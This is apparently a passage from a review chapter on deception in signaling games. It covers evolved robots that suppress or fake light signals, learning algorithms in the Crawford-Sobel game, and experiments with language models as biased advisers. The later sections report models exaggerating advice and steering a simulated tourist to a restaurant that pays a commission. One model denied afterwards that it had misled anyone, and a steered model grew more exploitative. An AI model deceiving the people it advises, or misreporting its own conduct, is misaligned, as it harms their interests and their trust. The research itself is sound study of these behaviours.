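Floreano and colleagues identified the codes by measuring signaling and response separately. They compared how often robots lit up near food and near poison, and they placed a robot half a meter from a lit, stationary one to see whether it moved closer. Among clones under colony selection, 12 of the 20 populations lit up mainly near food, and robots in all 12 approached blue light. The other eight lit up mainly near poison, and robots in seven of them avoided the light. As in Lewis's game, either code works as long as both sides use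 the same one. The food code scored higher, averaging about 260 against 197, partly because feeding robots stay in place and can keep signaling. But no population switched codes in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have ruined communication.

Unrelated robots under individual selection, by contrast, tended to light up far from the food in all 20 populations, yet in 17 of the 20 they still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues call this deceptive signaling. They suggest that robots first lit up at random, which made blue light common near the food because robots gathered there. Approaching blue light then helped robots find food, and robots could later exploit this response by lighting up elsewhere to draw competitors away. *After 150 years of watching*, a review of research on animal behavior, takes the result as a sign that functionally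 deceptive behavior can emerge even at low levels of complexity.

### False lights or missing lights

A robot can keep rivals from food by lighting up somewhere else, which is a false signal, or by staying dark while it feeds, which withholds information. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) returned to unrelated robots under individual selection and followed their signals through all 500 generations to find out how the behavior had developed.

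The experimenters first made every robot light up blue at random half the time. Once robots had evolved to find the food and stay there, blue light became concentrated around it, and from about the tenth generation onward robots were attracted to the light. The light was an inadvertent cue, like the noise an animal makes when it moves, because no robot had evolved to signal anything.

The experimenters measured how much this cue revealed. They divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light, and recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on, until the robot reached it. If $H$ is the entropy of these four proportions, the information is

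$$I = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

which is 0 if blue light says nothing about the direction of the food and 1 if it always predicts the direction. A robot would score 0.12, for example, if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52 percent of the time, instead of the 25 percent expected by chance, and in the other three equally often.

The experimenters then let the use of the lights evolve. Robots again began by lighting up at random, and information reached its maximum of 0.12 in generation 16. As more robots crowded around the food, selection favored those that lit up less, and information fell sharply until about generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison or elsewhere.

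Lighting up also became less common away from the food, though by less, which supports suppression more than false signaling. If lighting up there had lured rivals effectively, selection should have preserved it or made it more common. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same few connections control the light everywhere, so selection for darkness at the food could also have reduced lighting elsewhere.

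Mitri (2009) describes the same experiments in her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, and rejects the stronger interpretation. She writes that the robots concealed information by suppressing their signals, and did not evolve to deceive each other. The headline of a National Geographic article about the second study, *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, obscures this difference.

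Robots still approached blue light even when feeding robots rarely produced it, and an example with partly invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose five robots are feeding and light up 13 percent of the time, which was the average near food in the last generations, while the other five light up half the time. On average, 0.65 robots are then lit at the food and 2.5 elsewhere. About one light in five is therefore at the food, while the food disc covers only about 2 percent of the arena, so a robot is much more likely to find food by approaching a light than by going to a random spot.

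In this example, a light away from the food misleads because it raises the probability of food at that spot from about 2 to 21 percent even though there is none there. Fallis and Lewis would call the light deceptive only if the sender benefited from it, and nothing shows that the sender does. Selection is making the habit rarer, so it looks more like noise.

How to classify a robot that stays dark at the food depends on whether darkness counts as a signal. The cameras detect only red and blue light, so the robot is most naturally described as sending nothing and withholding information. But darkness can also mislead slightly, because when no light comes from the food disc, the probability of food there falls from about 2 percent to about 1 percent. The dark robots benefit and the others lose, so if darkness is a signal, it meets the payoff conditions of Skyrms's definition and also counts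 as misleading under the accuracy rules.

Mitri uses a simpler standard based on receivers' performance. She calls a signal deceptive if receivers do worse than they would without perceiving it, and unreliable if they do worse than they would with random signals. The lights were unreliable by this standard, since from generation 23 onward they carried less information than random lights but were still useful enough for robots to approach. The 4.7 percent loss in the earlier study can be consistent with this because it is a difference between whole populations, and a response that helps each robot find the food could still increase crowding for everyone.

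The lights never stopped carrying information about food, because the pressure to hide that information depended on how strongly other robots responded. As the lights revealed less, robots were less attracted to them, so a feeding robot lost less by lighting up. Selection became too weak to eliminate the signaling near food that mutation kept producing. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, while slightly more than a third were attracted to it at least twice as strongly as the average robot.

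Lowering the mutation rate in the second half of the experiment reduced lighting near food by a third but didn't reduce the information the lights gave about the food's location. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots also became better at finding food, so more of them gathered there and their less frequent lights revealed its location just as well. A robot that never used its light could therefore still lose its place at the food because of other robots' lights.

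The designers supplied the lights, separate visual inputs for red and blue, limited space at the food, and points for feeding. They didn't assign a meaning to blue light or reward robots for signaling. The conflict of interest came from how they chose which robots would be parents. When they selected whole colonies or used clones, robots with the same equipment evolved cooperative codes.

### Learning by trial and error in the Crawford-Sobel game

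Robots influence each other by moving as well as by signaling, which makes the equilibrium of their game hard to calculate. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) therefore let two simple learning programs play the Crawford-Sobel game, for which theory provides a benchmark.

Both programs use a form of Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much each choice is worth. The sender keeps a table with one number for every combination of state and message. After receiving a payoff, it moves the number for the combination it has just used part of the way toward that payoff:

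$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,m) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,m) + \alpha\,\big[r - Q_{\text{old}}(s,m)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the payoff, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, determines how far the estimate moves. Suppose the bias is 0.1, the state is 0.4, and the estimate for some message is −0.09. If the receiver answers with 0.4, the sender's payoff is −0.01. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the estimate rises to −0.082. The receiver keeps a similar table for combinations of message and act. Each program usually chooses the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others, less often as time passes. Neither program is given the bias or the other's payoffs.

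Condorelli and Furlan used six equally likely states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with six messages and eleven possible acts. They tested 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5, running each 1,000 times with new random starting estimates. The programs usually settled into stable behavior in less than a million rounds.

The intervals of the continuous game become groups of states here. For each level of bias, the most informative equilibrium is:

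| Bias | Groups of states | Information revealed | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Every state separate | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 56% | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 36% | 0.037 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0; 0.2 to 1 | 25% | 0.067 |
| Above 0.3 | All states together | 0% | 0.117 |

All the runs in this basic version converged, most of them to an equilibrium or very close to one. At the few levels of bias where they didn't get that close, neither program could have gained as much as 0.001 on average by changing its strategy. The messages became less informative as the bias increased. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the programs reached either the equilibrium in the table or the next most informative one.

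At lower biases, the programs communicated less than they could have. Full revelation is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, but the programs learned it only when the bias was almost zero. At about 0.05, they already used the code that the table gives for biases just above 0.1. They came closer to the best equilibrium when they had more time to experiment. A failure to reveal everything can therefore result from incomplete learning as well as from the bias, and an experimenter who saw only the final messages couldn't tell which was the cause.

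Senders using the settled codes withhold information. Their messages began as meaningless symbols, so none can be a lie by Sobel's definition. Like the biased adviser's messages, they never mislead by the logarithmic rule, but in some states they can still cause what Sobel calls damage.

These conclusions apply to the codes the programs had learned by the end of training. They don't rule out the kind of temporary deception that occurs in Fallis and Lewis's two-signal game.

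In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan see this as possible manipulation but say they have no convincing explanation. They suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good replies. This can't fully explain the loss, because a receiver that always chooses a best reply does at least as well as one that ignores the messages, however it breaks ties. The receiver must have learned a poor reply, perhaps because it stopped experimenting too soon. Without examining its reply to each message, we can't tell whether the sender's code misled it or it misread an accurate code.

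The designers supplied the payoffs and enough messages for each state to have its own. When they allowed only three messages, the programs tended to settle on the most informative code possible with three.

### A learning sender and a receiver who keeps up

Condorelli and Furlan's stable codes depend on how the other side learns. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, kept the learning sender but paired it with a receiver that always knows its current strategy and makes the best reply. They have in mind a platform such as Airbnb that suggests prices to many hosts, none of whom tries to influence what the algorithm learns.

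When the players have the same interests, the sender learns a highly informative code. In simulations with 21 states, the code always gave the players at least 98 percent of the possible gain from communication, even when the sender started by babbling. Babbling is unstable because any small, accidental link between a message and a state makes the receiver's reply slightly better in that state. The sender then uses the message more often in that state, which strengthens the link.

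Calvano and colleagues prove that when the sender prefers higher acts than the receiver does, its strategy doesn't settle at any equilibrium of the Crawford-Sobel game, including babbling. The proof assumes that the sender continues to experiment a little and that this bias is more than half the distance between neighboring states. They also prove that the sender could settle only near an equilibrium, so its strategy must keep changing.

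In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the sender uses the same message for all of the highest states. Nearly every lower state has its own message, but the assignments keep changing in a pattern that the researchers compare to an escalator.

To see how the escalator works, suppose the bias is 0.1, the 21 states are 0.05 apart, and each lower state currently has its own message. In state 0.20, the sender's ideal act is 0.30. An honest message earns it −0.01, but when it randomly tries the message for 0.30, it earns almost 0. The sender therefore begins to use that message in state 0.20 too. Once the message is equally common in both states, the receiver answers it with 0.25. This lowers the sender's payoff in state 0.30, where its ideal act is 0.40, so it switches to a higher message there as well.

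Meanwhile, the lowest messages fall out of use. Once the sender uses a message only in random experiments, the message is about equally likely to come from any state, so the receiver responds with roughly 0.5. That response is ideal for the sender in state 0.40, so the sender adopts the abandoned message in states near the middle. The message now indicates a middle state, the sender begins to use it in lower states too, and the process continues.

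The first step of such an imitation does mislead the receiver. Let $x$ be how often the sender uses the message for 0.30 in state 0.20, and assume it always uses this message in state 0.30. If we ignore random experiments, the probability of state 0.20 after the message is $x/(1+x)$. By the logarithmic rule, the message misleads in state 0.20 as long as this probability is below the prior of 1/21, or equivalently, $x$ is below 5 percent. By the Brier rule, it misleads until $x$ reaches about 45 percent. The sender gains from the imitation because the receiver chooses an act close to 0.30, and the receiver loses because 0.20 would have been right.

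This has the main features of functional deception, although the receiver knows the sender's strategy exactly. As in the two-signal mating game, the imitation is most misleading while it is rare. In that game it misleads only once before the code settles, but here new imitations keep starting. Each misleading phase is probably brief, because the simulated sender quickly switches to whichever message has the higher estimate.

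Despite these phases, both players do better on average than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium, because the changing messages reveal more than stable groups of states would. Martínez described codes that divide the benefits of communication more fairly, but selfish players would abandon them. In the escalator, the sender also keeps abandoning its code, but the receiver adapts so quickly that communication survives.

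Condorelli and Furlan's programs probably behave differently for two reasons. They gradually stop experimenting, which allows a code to become fixed. Their receiver also updates its estimate for a message only when it receives that message, so an abandoned message doesn't automatically come to mean "somewhere in the middle". A slower decline in experimentation brought Condorelli and Furlan's programs closer to the best equilibrium, but it lowered the payoff of Calvano and colleagues' biased sender.

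In the escalator, the designers supplied a receiver that is never out of date. Calvano and colleagues obtain similar results with a receiver that has to learn, provided it learns faster than the sender. For a slower receiver, they only conjecture that the cycles might grow or that communication might collapse into babbling. A person who follows an algorithm's advice could easily learn more slowly than the algorithm. That person would keep trusting a message after the algorithm had started using it in other states, so the misleading phases would last longer and the person's errors could become systematic.

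### Neural networks with partly opposed interests

A table of estimates becomes impractical when there are many states or messages. Neural networks can handle more complicated signals, but before 2021 researchers had mostly failed to get networks with conflicting interests to communicate. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, notes the familiar problem that receivers have little reason to listen to a self-interested sender.

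In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) used standard learning methods to train networks in a version of the Crawford-Sobel game played on a circle. A circle has no highest state, so there is no point where exaggeration has to stop. The networks learned to communicate when their interests only partly conflicted, and they communicated more when their interests were closer. Communication emerged only if both sides benefited from it.

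The result agrees with Condorelli and Furlan's but is harder to interpret because the circular game's equilibria have not been worked out. We can't tell whether the networks withheld as much information as their interests required or learned imperfectly. A receiver that benefits on average may also be misled in particular states. The designers again supplied the payoffs and a channel without preset meanings, so a message could mislead but could not be a lie in Sobel's sense.

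Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, which matters for how experimenters measure success. The survey describes a method in which experimenters silence a sender and record how much the others' behavior changes. Some researchers reward senders for having a large effect, to encourage useful signals. But a false message that sends the receiver to the wrong place can change its behavior as much as a true one, so this reward could also train a sender to mislead.

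## Language models as biased advisers

Language models enter a signaling game with a shared language, whereas robots and simple learning programs have to build a code out of meaningless signals. Companies also use language models to advise people whose interests may differ from the company's. For example, a shop that profits from every purchase may use one as a sales assistant. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the biased adviser and compared their messages with the Crawford-Sobel equilibrium.

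### Eight models and a statistical client

Each prompt gave a model the state (a number between 0 and 1), its bias (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12) and its aim, and asked for one short message without an explanation. The prompt had three wordings. A neutral one only described the game, a second told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third stressed accurate and honest communication but didn't state the receiver's aim. The wording didn't change the incentives or, therefore, the equilibrium.

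The first run followed a preregistered plan. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B on 200 states for every combination of model, bias and wording, for a total of 12,000 calls. The researchers later added GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, which are reasoning models that work through a problem in text before they answer. Further tests brought the total to 39,569 calls.

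The researchers replaced the real client with a decoder, a statistical procedure that estimates the state from the message. For each combination of model, bias and wording, the decoder learned from 160 of the 200 messages and their true states, then estimated the states for the other 40. The researchers repeated this with different splits until the decoder had interpreted all 200 messages. The decoder therefore represents a client who has already compared many of this adviser's messages with the true states, and it learns to subtract 0.12 if the adviser always adds that amount.

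To measure how much the messages reveal, the researchers divided the scale into 20 equal bins and calculated how far the decoder's act $A$ reduces uncertainty about which bin $S$ contains the state:

$$I_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A)}{\log_2 20}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The numerator is the mutual information between state and act. Dividing it by $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits, makes the measure 1 if the act always identifies the bin and 0 if the adviser babbles. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals that meet at 0.26. Knowing which interval contains the state provides about 0.79 bits, so the normalized value is 0.18.

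### What the models announced

All eight models revealed more than the equilibrium allows, which economists call over-revelation or over-communication. Their combined score fell from about 0.96 at a bias of 0.01 to about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, while the equilibrium values fall from 0.53 to 0.18.

The results for the first four models show what the messages were like. The last column gives the average amount by which the announced number exceeded the state, calculated from a line that the researchers fitted to the announcements:

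| Bias | Information, models | Information, equilibrium | Client's loss, models | Client's loss, equilibrium | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 | 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.0010 | 0.0132 | 0.032 |
| 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.0035 | 0.0263 | 0.061 |
| 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.0103 | 0.0352 | 0.082 |

Hasani Balyani and colleagues summarize this behavior as announcing the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.12, the fitted line is $m = 0.130 + 0.904s$, where $m$ is the announced number and $s$ is the state. The constant is close to the bias, but the slope below 1 means the exaggeration shrinks as the state rises. Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable if no announcement goes above 1. A sender that always added 0.12 up to that limit would produce a slope of 0.96 and an average exaggeration of 0.113. The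 actual average was only 0.082, so the models either usually added somewhat less than their bias or added all of it only some of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to the bias and averaged 0.97 on the information measure across the positive biases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 0.78.

The messages carried less information as the bias grew, as theory predicts, but part of the decline could come from inconsistent exaggeration rather than strategic vagueness. Suppose an adviser adds her bias to half of her messages at random. With a bias of 0.12, "0.42" can mean 0.42 or 0.30, and the client's best guess is off by 0.06. With a bias of 0.01, his best guess is off by only 0.005. Inconsistent exaggeration can't explain the whole decline, because it would cause a loss of at most 0.0036 (0.06 squared) at the highest bias, and the client's actual loss was 0.0103.

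### The same message to two clients

Take an adviser with a bias of 0.12 who observes 0.30 and announces 0.42. If the client knows her habit, he subtracts 0.12 and invests 0.30. She has gained nothing, since she would have got the same result by saying "0.30" to a client who expected honesty. If he takes her number at face value, he invests 0.42, which is exactly what she wants. Ignoring the limit at the top of the scale, the average losses are:

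| What happens | Client's loss | Adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Client subtracts the bias | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Client believes the number | 0.0144 | 0 |
| Two-interval equilibrium | 0.035 | 0.050 |

The 0.0144 is the square of the bias. Both players, even the client who believes the exaggerated number, do better in either of the first two rows than in equilibrium. But neither row is an equilibrium, since in each, one player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

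The preprint's description of the equilibrium as the strategic optimum is therefore misleading. The partition is the adviser's best reply only to a client who expects it. With a client who understands her, her loss from the partition is more than three times her loss from full revelation. Even the less precise messages that the first four models sent would give the adviser a loss of about 0.025 against the decoder, which is half her equilibrium loss. A model that doesn't play the equilibrium hasn't necessarily sacrificed its own payoff to be honest.

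By Sobel's definition, reporting "0.42" deceives a client who believes it, because "0.30" would have given him the right answer. It doesn't deceive a client who subtracts the expected inflation, and the honest number would mislead him, as in Kartik's inflated language.

The information measure can't distinguish these cases, because the decoder always learns the adviser's habit first. An adviser who announced 1 minus the state would also score close to 1, although she would badly mislead anyone who took her literally. A high score means that a client who knew the adviser's habit could work out the state. The word "truthful" in the preprint's title suggests more than that. A person who asks a sales assistant one question doesn't have 160 earlier answers from which to learn the assistant's habit.

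The message "0.42" may not be a lie, because the prompts didn't specify whether a number reports the state or recommends an act, and the models usually sent little more than a number. It is false if it reports the state, but if it is a recommendation, it expresses what the adviser wants, and whether it is false depends on what a client may expect from advice. Requiring every message to begin with "The state is" would remove this ambiguity.

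The choice of measure also limits the comparison between prompts. Telling a model to maximize its payoff, rather than stressing honesty, raised the information score by 0.037 with the main decoder and lowered it by 0.022 with a decoder that reads the announced number directly. Hasani Balyani and colleagues reasonably conclude that the wording had little effect on how much the models revealed. But a prompt that stopped a model from exaggerating would barely change this score, because predictably announcing 0.42 when the true value is 0.30 is as informative as announcing 0.30. Measuring how much the models exaggerate under each prompt would better test whether an appeal to honesty works.

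### Ability and inclination

A model might reveal the state because it doesn't understand the game. The researchers checked this by asking the first four models which act each player would like best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 15 questions correctly, while GPT-4o got 13 right, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 10 and Llama got only one. The overall pass rate was 65 percent, well below the plan's minimum of 90 percent. Hasani Balyani and colleagues attribute this mainly to Llama, which may just have repeated the number in its prompt, and they report that leaving Llama out doesn't change the main result. Without Llama, the pass rate is still only 84 percent. The evidence that a model understood the conflict and revealed the state anyway is strongest for Claude.

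The researchers then tested whether the models could find the equilibrium if they were looking for it. A new prompt told the sender how many intervals the equilibrium has but not their boundaries. With a bias of 0.12, a model told that there are two intervals has to work out that the boundary between them is at 0.26. An even split would put it at 0.5, so a correct answer is unlikely to be a guess.

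In a control, the researchers gave a number of intervals that was two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. The table shows how often each reasoning model stated the correct equilibrium interval, first with the right hint and then with the wrong one:

| Model | Bias 0.01 | Bias 0.04 | Bias 0.08 | Bias 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98%, 9% | 99%, 14% | 96%, 35% | 84%, 29% |
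| GPT-5.5 | 80%, 0% | 80%, 2% | 65%, 1% | 75%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27%, 1% | 28%, 1% | 41%, 0% | 64%, 1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 41%, 0% | 45%, 0% | 20%, 0% | 21%, 1% |

The four older models never exceeded half a percent, even with the right hint. At a bias of 0.04, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more intervals than the hint called for and chose its own boundaries for them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ignored the hint.

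Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can play the equilibrium but are not inclined to. The models have this ability only in a limited sense. They can often calculate the boundaries when the prompt gives the right number of intervals, but when it gives a wrong number, they seldom return to the right partition, although a short calculation shows that the number is impossible. They may have failed to detect the error, or they may have detected it and followed the prompt anyway.

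The control is also incomplete. The reasoning models deliberated two to three times longer on the impossible task, and two cells of the table have fewer than half of the 200 planned answers (89 for GPT-5.5 at 0.12 and 88 for Kimi-K3 at 0.04). Most of the missing answers form continuous blocks in a random sequence of states, so they probably don't bias the rates. Fourteen others are missing because the model never produced a complete message, and those may have been the hardest cases.

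The hint's effect is less clear as evidence about inclination. The hint reveals that the experimenter expects intervals, which may change the model's understanding of the task as much as its strategy. Following the hint can also increase the sender's loss. At a bias of 0.01, the sender loses 0.0001 under full revelation and 0.0034 in the equilibrium, and the researchers found that the reasoning models did worse when they moved toward the equilibrium. Even a model that could calculate the partition would have had a good reason not to use it against this decoder.

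### Two measurements that went wrong

Someone who looked only at the decoder's average scores could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion, that language models play the Crawford-Sobel equilibrium. The researchers' algorithm for the decoder relied on sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Embeddings place sentences with similar meanings close together but represent the size of a number poorly. On its own, this decoder gave an average information score of 0.30 over the positive biases, almost the same as the equilibrium average of 0.32.

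The error shows up in a planned check at zero bias, where the model has no reason to hide anything and a working decoder should recover the state almost perfectly. The researchers had required the decoder to explain at least 80 percent of the variation in the state, but the embedding decoder explained only 53 percent. It fell short because it handled numbers poorly. More than 98 percent of the messages contain a number, often just a string such as "0.0592", which a person could easily read. The main results therefore come from a hybrid decoder that uses the number if there is one and embeddings otherwise. It explains 99 percent of the variation at zero bias and gives an average score of 0.86 at positive biases.

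A simpler decoder that takes the announced number as the act scores 0.70. Part of this gap probably comes from the bins. Adding 0.12 to every state loses almost no information, but 0.12 is not a multiple of the 0.05 bin width, so states from one bin are split across two and the score falls. The hybrid avoids this because it first converts the announcement back into an estimate of the state. Even the lower score is more than twice the equilibrium's, so the finding of over-revelation holds with either decoder.

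The second faulty measurement was in the registered plan itself. It was meant to count the intervals in a model's messages by fitting a staircase to the decoder's acts and scoring each fit by its squared error plus a penalty of 5.3 per step. With 200 states and a perfectly honest sender, a one-step fit has a squared error of only about 17. The score is therefore about 22 with one step, compared with 15 with two and 18 with three. The procedure picks the lowest score and reports two intervals, even though the messages fully reveal the state.

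This procedure couldn't return more than two for any sender. It reported 2.00 at biases from 0 to 0.08 and 1.92 at 0.12, where theory happens to predict two. The researchers later found the mistake by testing the procedure on an artificial sender that follows the equilibrium exactly. They replaced it with a version that scales the errors by an independent estimate of the noise, and they now require any procedure of this kind to correctly identify both an equilibrium sender and a babbling one. They had registered the original method in advance, which prevented them from choosing a convenient measure afterwards but couldn't ensure that the measure worked.

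### Human advisers over-communicate too

People also reveal more than the equilibrium allows. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students at UCLA play a version with five states (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) and acts from 1 to 9. The sender's favorite act exceeded the state by $d$. Her message had the form "The number I received is", followed by a number, and no two players met more than once. The table gives correlations, with the prediction for the most informative equilibrium first:

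| $d$ | State and message | Message and act | State and act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

When $d$ was 1.2 or more, senders revealed more and receivers relied on the messages more than predicted. Yet when $d$ was 1.2 or 2, receivers' acts matched the states less well than they would have in equilibrium, because receivers often misjudged the sender, either believing an exaggeration or discounting an honest report.

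The most striking case is $d = 4$, where theory predicts babbling. Senders averaged 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5, and receivers 65.8 instead of 71.6. Receivers would have scored higher on average by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Over-communication therefore helped the human senders and hurt the receivers, whereas the decoder always benefits from additional information because it can interpret it correctly.

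Cai and Wang followed 32 players through 31 rounds with $d = 4$ and sorted them by behavior. As senders, two usually told the truth. Eight usually added 4 to the state, or announced 9 if the sum was higher, which is the language models' strategy on a coarser scale. Ten usually sent 9 whatever the state was. As receivers, three usually believed the message, three subtracted the bias, and eleven mostly ignored it. The others used more complicated strategies or no identifiable one.

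Against this mixture of receivers, honest senders could expect about 23 points and senders who added the bias about 46. Exaggerating would thus have doubled a sender's earnings against people, although it gains nothing against a decoder. A receiver who believed every message could expect 58 points, compared with 72 for one who always chose 5.

Models' messages may be about as informative as people's. Dividing $d$ by 10 makes it roughly comparable to the bias on a scale from 0 to 1, so $d = 1.2$ corresponds to 0.12. The students' messages then account for about 80 percent of the variation in the state, and the first four models' messages for about 88 percent. This comparison is rough because there were only 70 human messages and the students and models played different games. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) examines whether models reproduce, amplify or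 weaken human biases in communication, and these percentages are too close to show whether models reproduce or amplify them.

People and language models could also behave similarly for different reasons. Cai and Wang attribute their results to limits on how many steps ahead players reason. A sender who adds her bias is making the best reply to a receiver who believes everything, and she doesn't consider that he might subtract it. A language model may reason this way too, or it may just add two numbers that appear side by side in its prompt. Hasani Balyani and colleagues suggest that training may also influence the behavior, since developers train these models to follow instructions helpfully and truthfully. Their experiment includes no models without such training, so it can't test this.

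Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication among Taiwanese players. The evidence about learning is mixed. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds, but Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, found that in a game with two competing senders, exaggeration increased over time and communication broke down.

The language models could not learn this way, because each message was a separate query and no receiver replied. Hasani Balyani and colleagues suggest extending the tests to conversations over several turns, negative biases and more models. They don't claim that language models are honest in general. Biases above 0.25 would also be worth adding, because in that range theory predicts babbling and the human receivers lost the most by listening. The existing tests are cheap to repeat, since the first run cost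 about five dollars.

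## Language models that can profit from a false message

*Deception: The Role of Consequences* (Gneezy, 2005) reports an experiment in which one of two possible messages is plainly false. This avoids a problem that arises when a biased adviser announces a number, where it can be hard to tell whether she is reporting the state or recommending an act. In the experiment, two options, A and B, divide money between a sender and a receiver, and only the sender knows the amounts. She tells the receiver either that A will earn him more than B or that B will earn him more than A. He then chooses an option and never learns what the other would have paid.

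Gneezy used three sets of payoffs, shown here in dollars with the sender's first. Option A always pays the receiver more and option B always pays the sender more, so recommending B is a lie. The last column shows how many people in separate groups took B when they could choose the division themselves.

| Sender's gain, receiver's loss | Option A | Option B | Senders who lied | Took B when free to choose |
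|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 36% | 66% |
| 1, 10 | 5, 15 | 6, 5 | 17% | 42% |
| 10, 10 | 5, 15 | 15, 5 | 52% | 90% |

People lied more often when the lie earned them more, and less often when it did more harm. Most of the lies worked, since 78 percent of receivers followed the recommendation.

The last column shows that many senders who told the truth may not have wanted B in the first place. If senders had the same preferences as the people who chose freely, about 55, 40 and 58 percent of those who wanted B were willing to lie for it. These figures vary less than the raw lying rates, so the payoffs may have affected what people wanted more than how they felt about lying. Likewise, a language model that recommends A may be avoiding a lie or just favoring the outcome that is better for the receiver. None of the language-model studies below includes a free choice that would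 distinguish these explanations.

Gneezy's measure also misses senders who mislead by telling the truth because they expect the receiver to do the opposite of what they say. Because the receiver knows nothing about how the payoffs were determined, there is no agreed prior from which to compute his best reply. The game identifies lies clearly, but it is less useful than Lewis's or Crawford and Sobel's for working out what a receiver should believe.

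### A consultant with a commission

*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) turns the biased-adviser game into a conversation between two language models. One plays Maya, a food blogger in Honolulu, and the other plays Alex, a tourist who wants authentic Hawaiian food. Maya must recommend one of two restaurants. She knows that Luau is cheap and authentic, while Coco is overpriced and only partly authentic but pays her a 20 percent commission.

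GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each played Maya under two prompts. One told her to balance her business needs with her reputation and the client's satisfaction. The other told her to steer Alex to Coco and to lie or manipulate him if he had doubts. There were also three settings. In the first, Alex trusted Maya fully and they had no history. In the other two, they could both see past consultations, and Alex trusted her either fully or only partly.

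Under the first prompt, three of the four models recommended Coco in most cases when there was full trust and a history, including Claude in 85 percent of cases. When Alex trusted Maya only partly, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama recommended it in at most half of cases. When a model recommended Coco without instructions to scheme, Alex chose it 95 to 100 percent of the time. These figures are rough because the three settings had only 30, 20 and 15 trials per model. With 20 trials, an observed rate of 85 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 64 to 95 percent.

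Pham counts every recommendation of Coco as scheming, which is a much broader category than lying in Gneezy's game. "I recommend Coco" isn't false by itself, though it suggests to a client who has asked for authentic food that Coco is the more authentic of the two. Maya would also count as scheming if she disclosed her commission and still recommended Coco. The prompt also told her to consider her business needs, so a model that recommended Coco may have been following instructions as it understood them.

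Alex's high rate of agreement is weak evidence of Maya's skill, because he had no other information about the restaurants and little time to look for any. The study's formal model doesn't help interpret the results either. It uses the Crawford-Sobel payoff formula, which the language models never saw, with Luau as state 1, Coco as state 0 and a positive bias. But a positive bias would make Maya want an act above 1, even further from Coco, so representing her commission would require a negative bias.

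Researchers can also ask the model whether it meant to mislead. After the games in which the prompt instructed Maya to lie and manipulate, Pham asked Maya whether she had tried to mislead the other player in any way. GPT-4o always said yes, while Claude always said no, although it had steered Alex to Coco with near-perfect success. A model's answer afterwards evidently can't settle whether its recommendation was deceptive.

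### Exploitation without lying

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, used an adapted version of Gneezy's game to ask whether a tendency to exploit people brings a tendency to deceive them. They studied Llama 3.3 70B with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that researchers can label. They had the model answer 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind and honest one. They picked the three features that best distinguished the manipulative answers, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". They then steered the model by artificially strengthening these features while it answered new questions.

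The steered model became more exploitative. On a 1-to-5 scale, its willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4, and its willingness to let a profitable misunderstanding continue rose from 2 to 3.6. Its scores on two items about deception, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer, stayed at 1.

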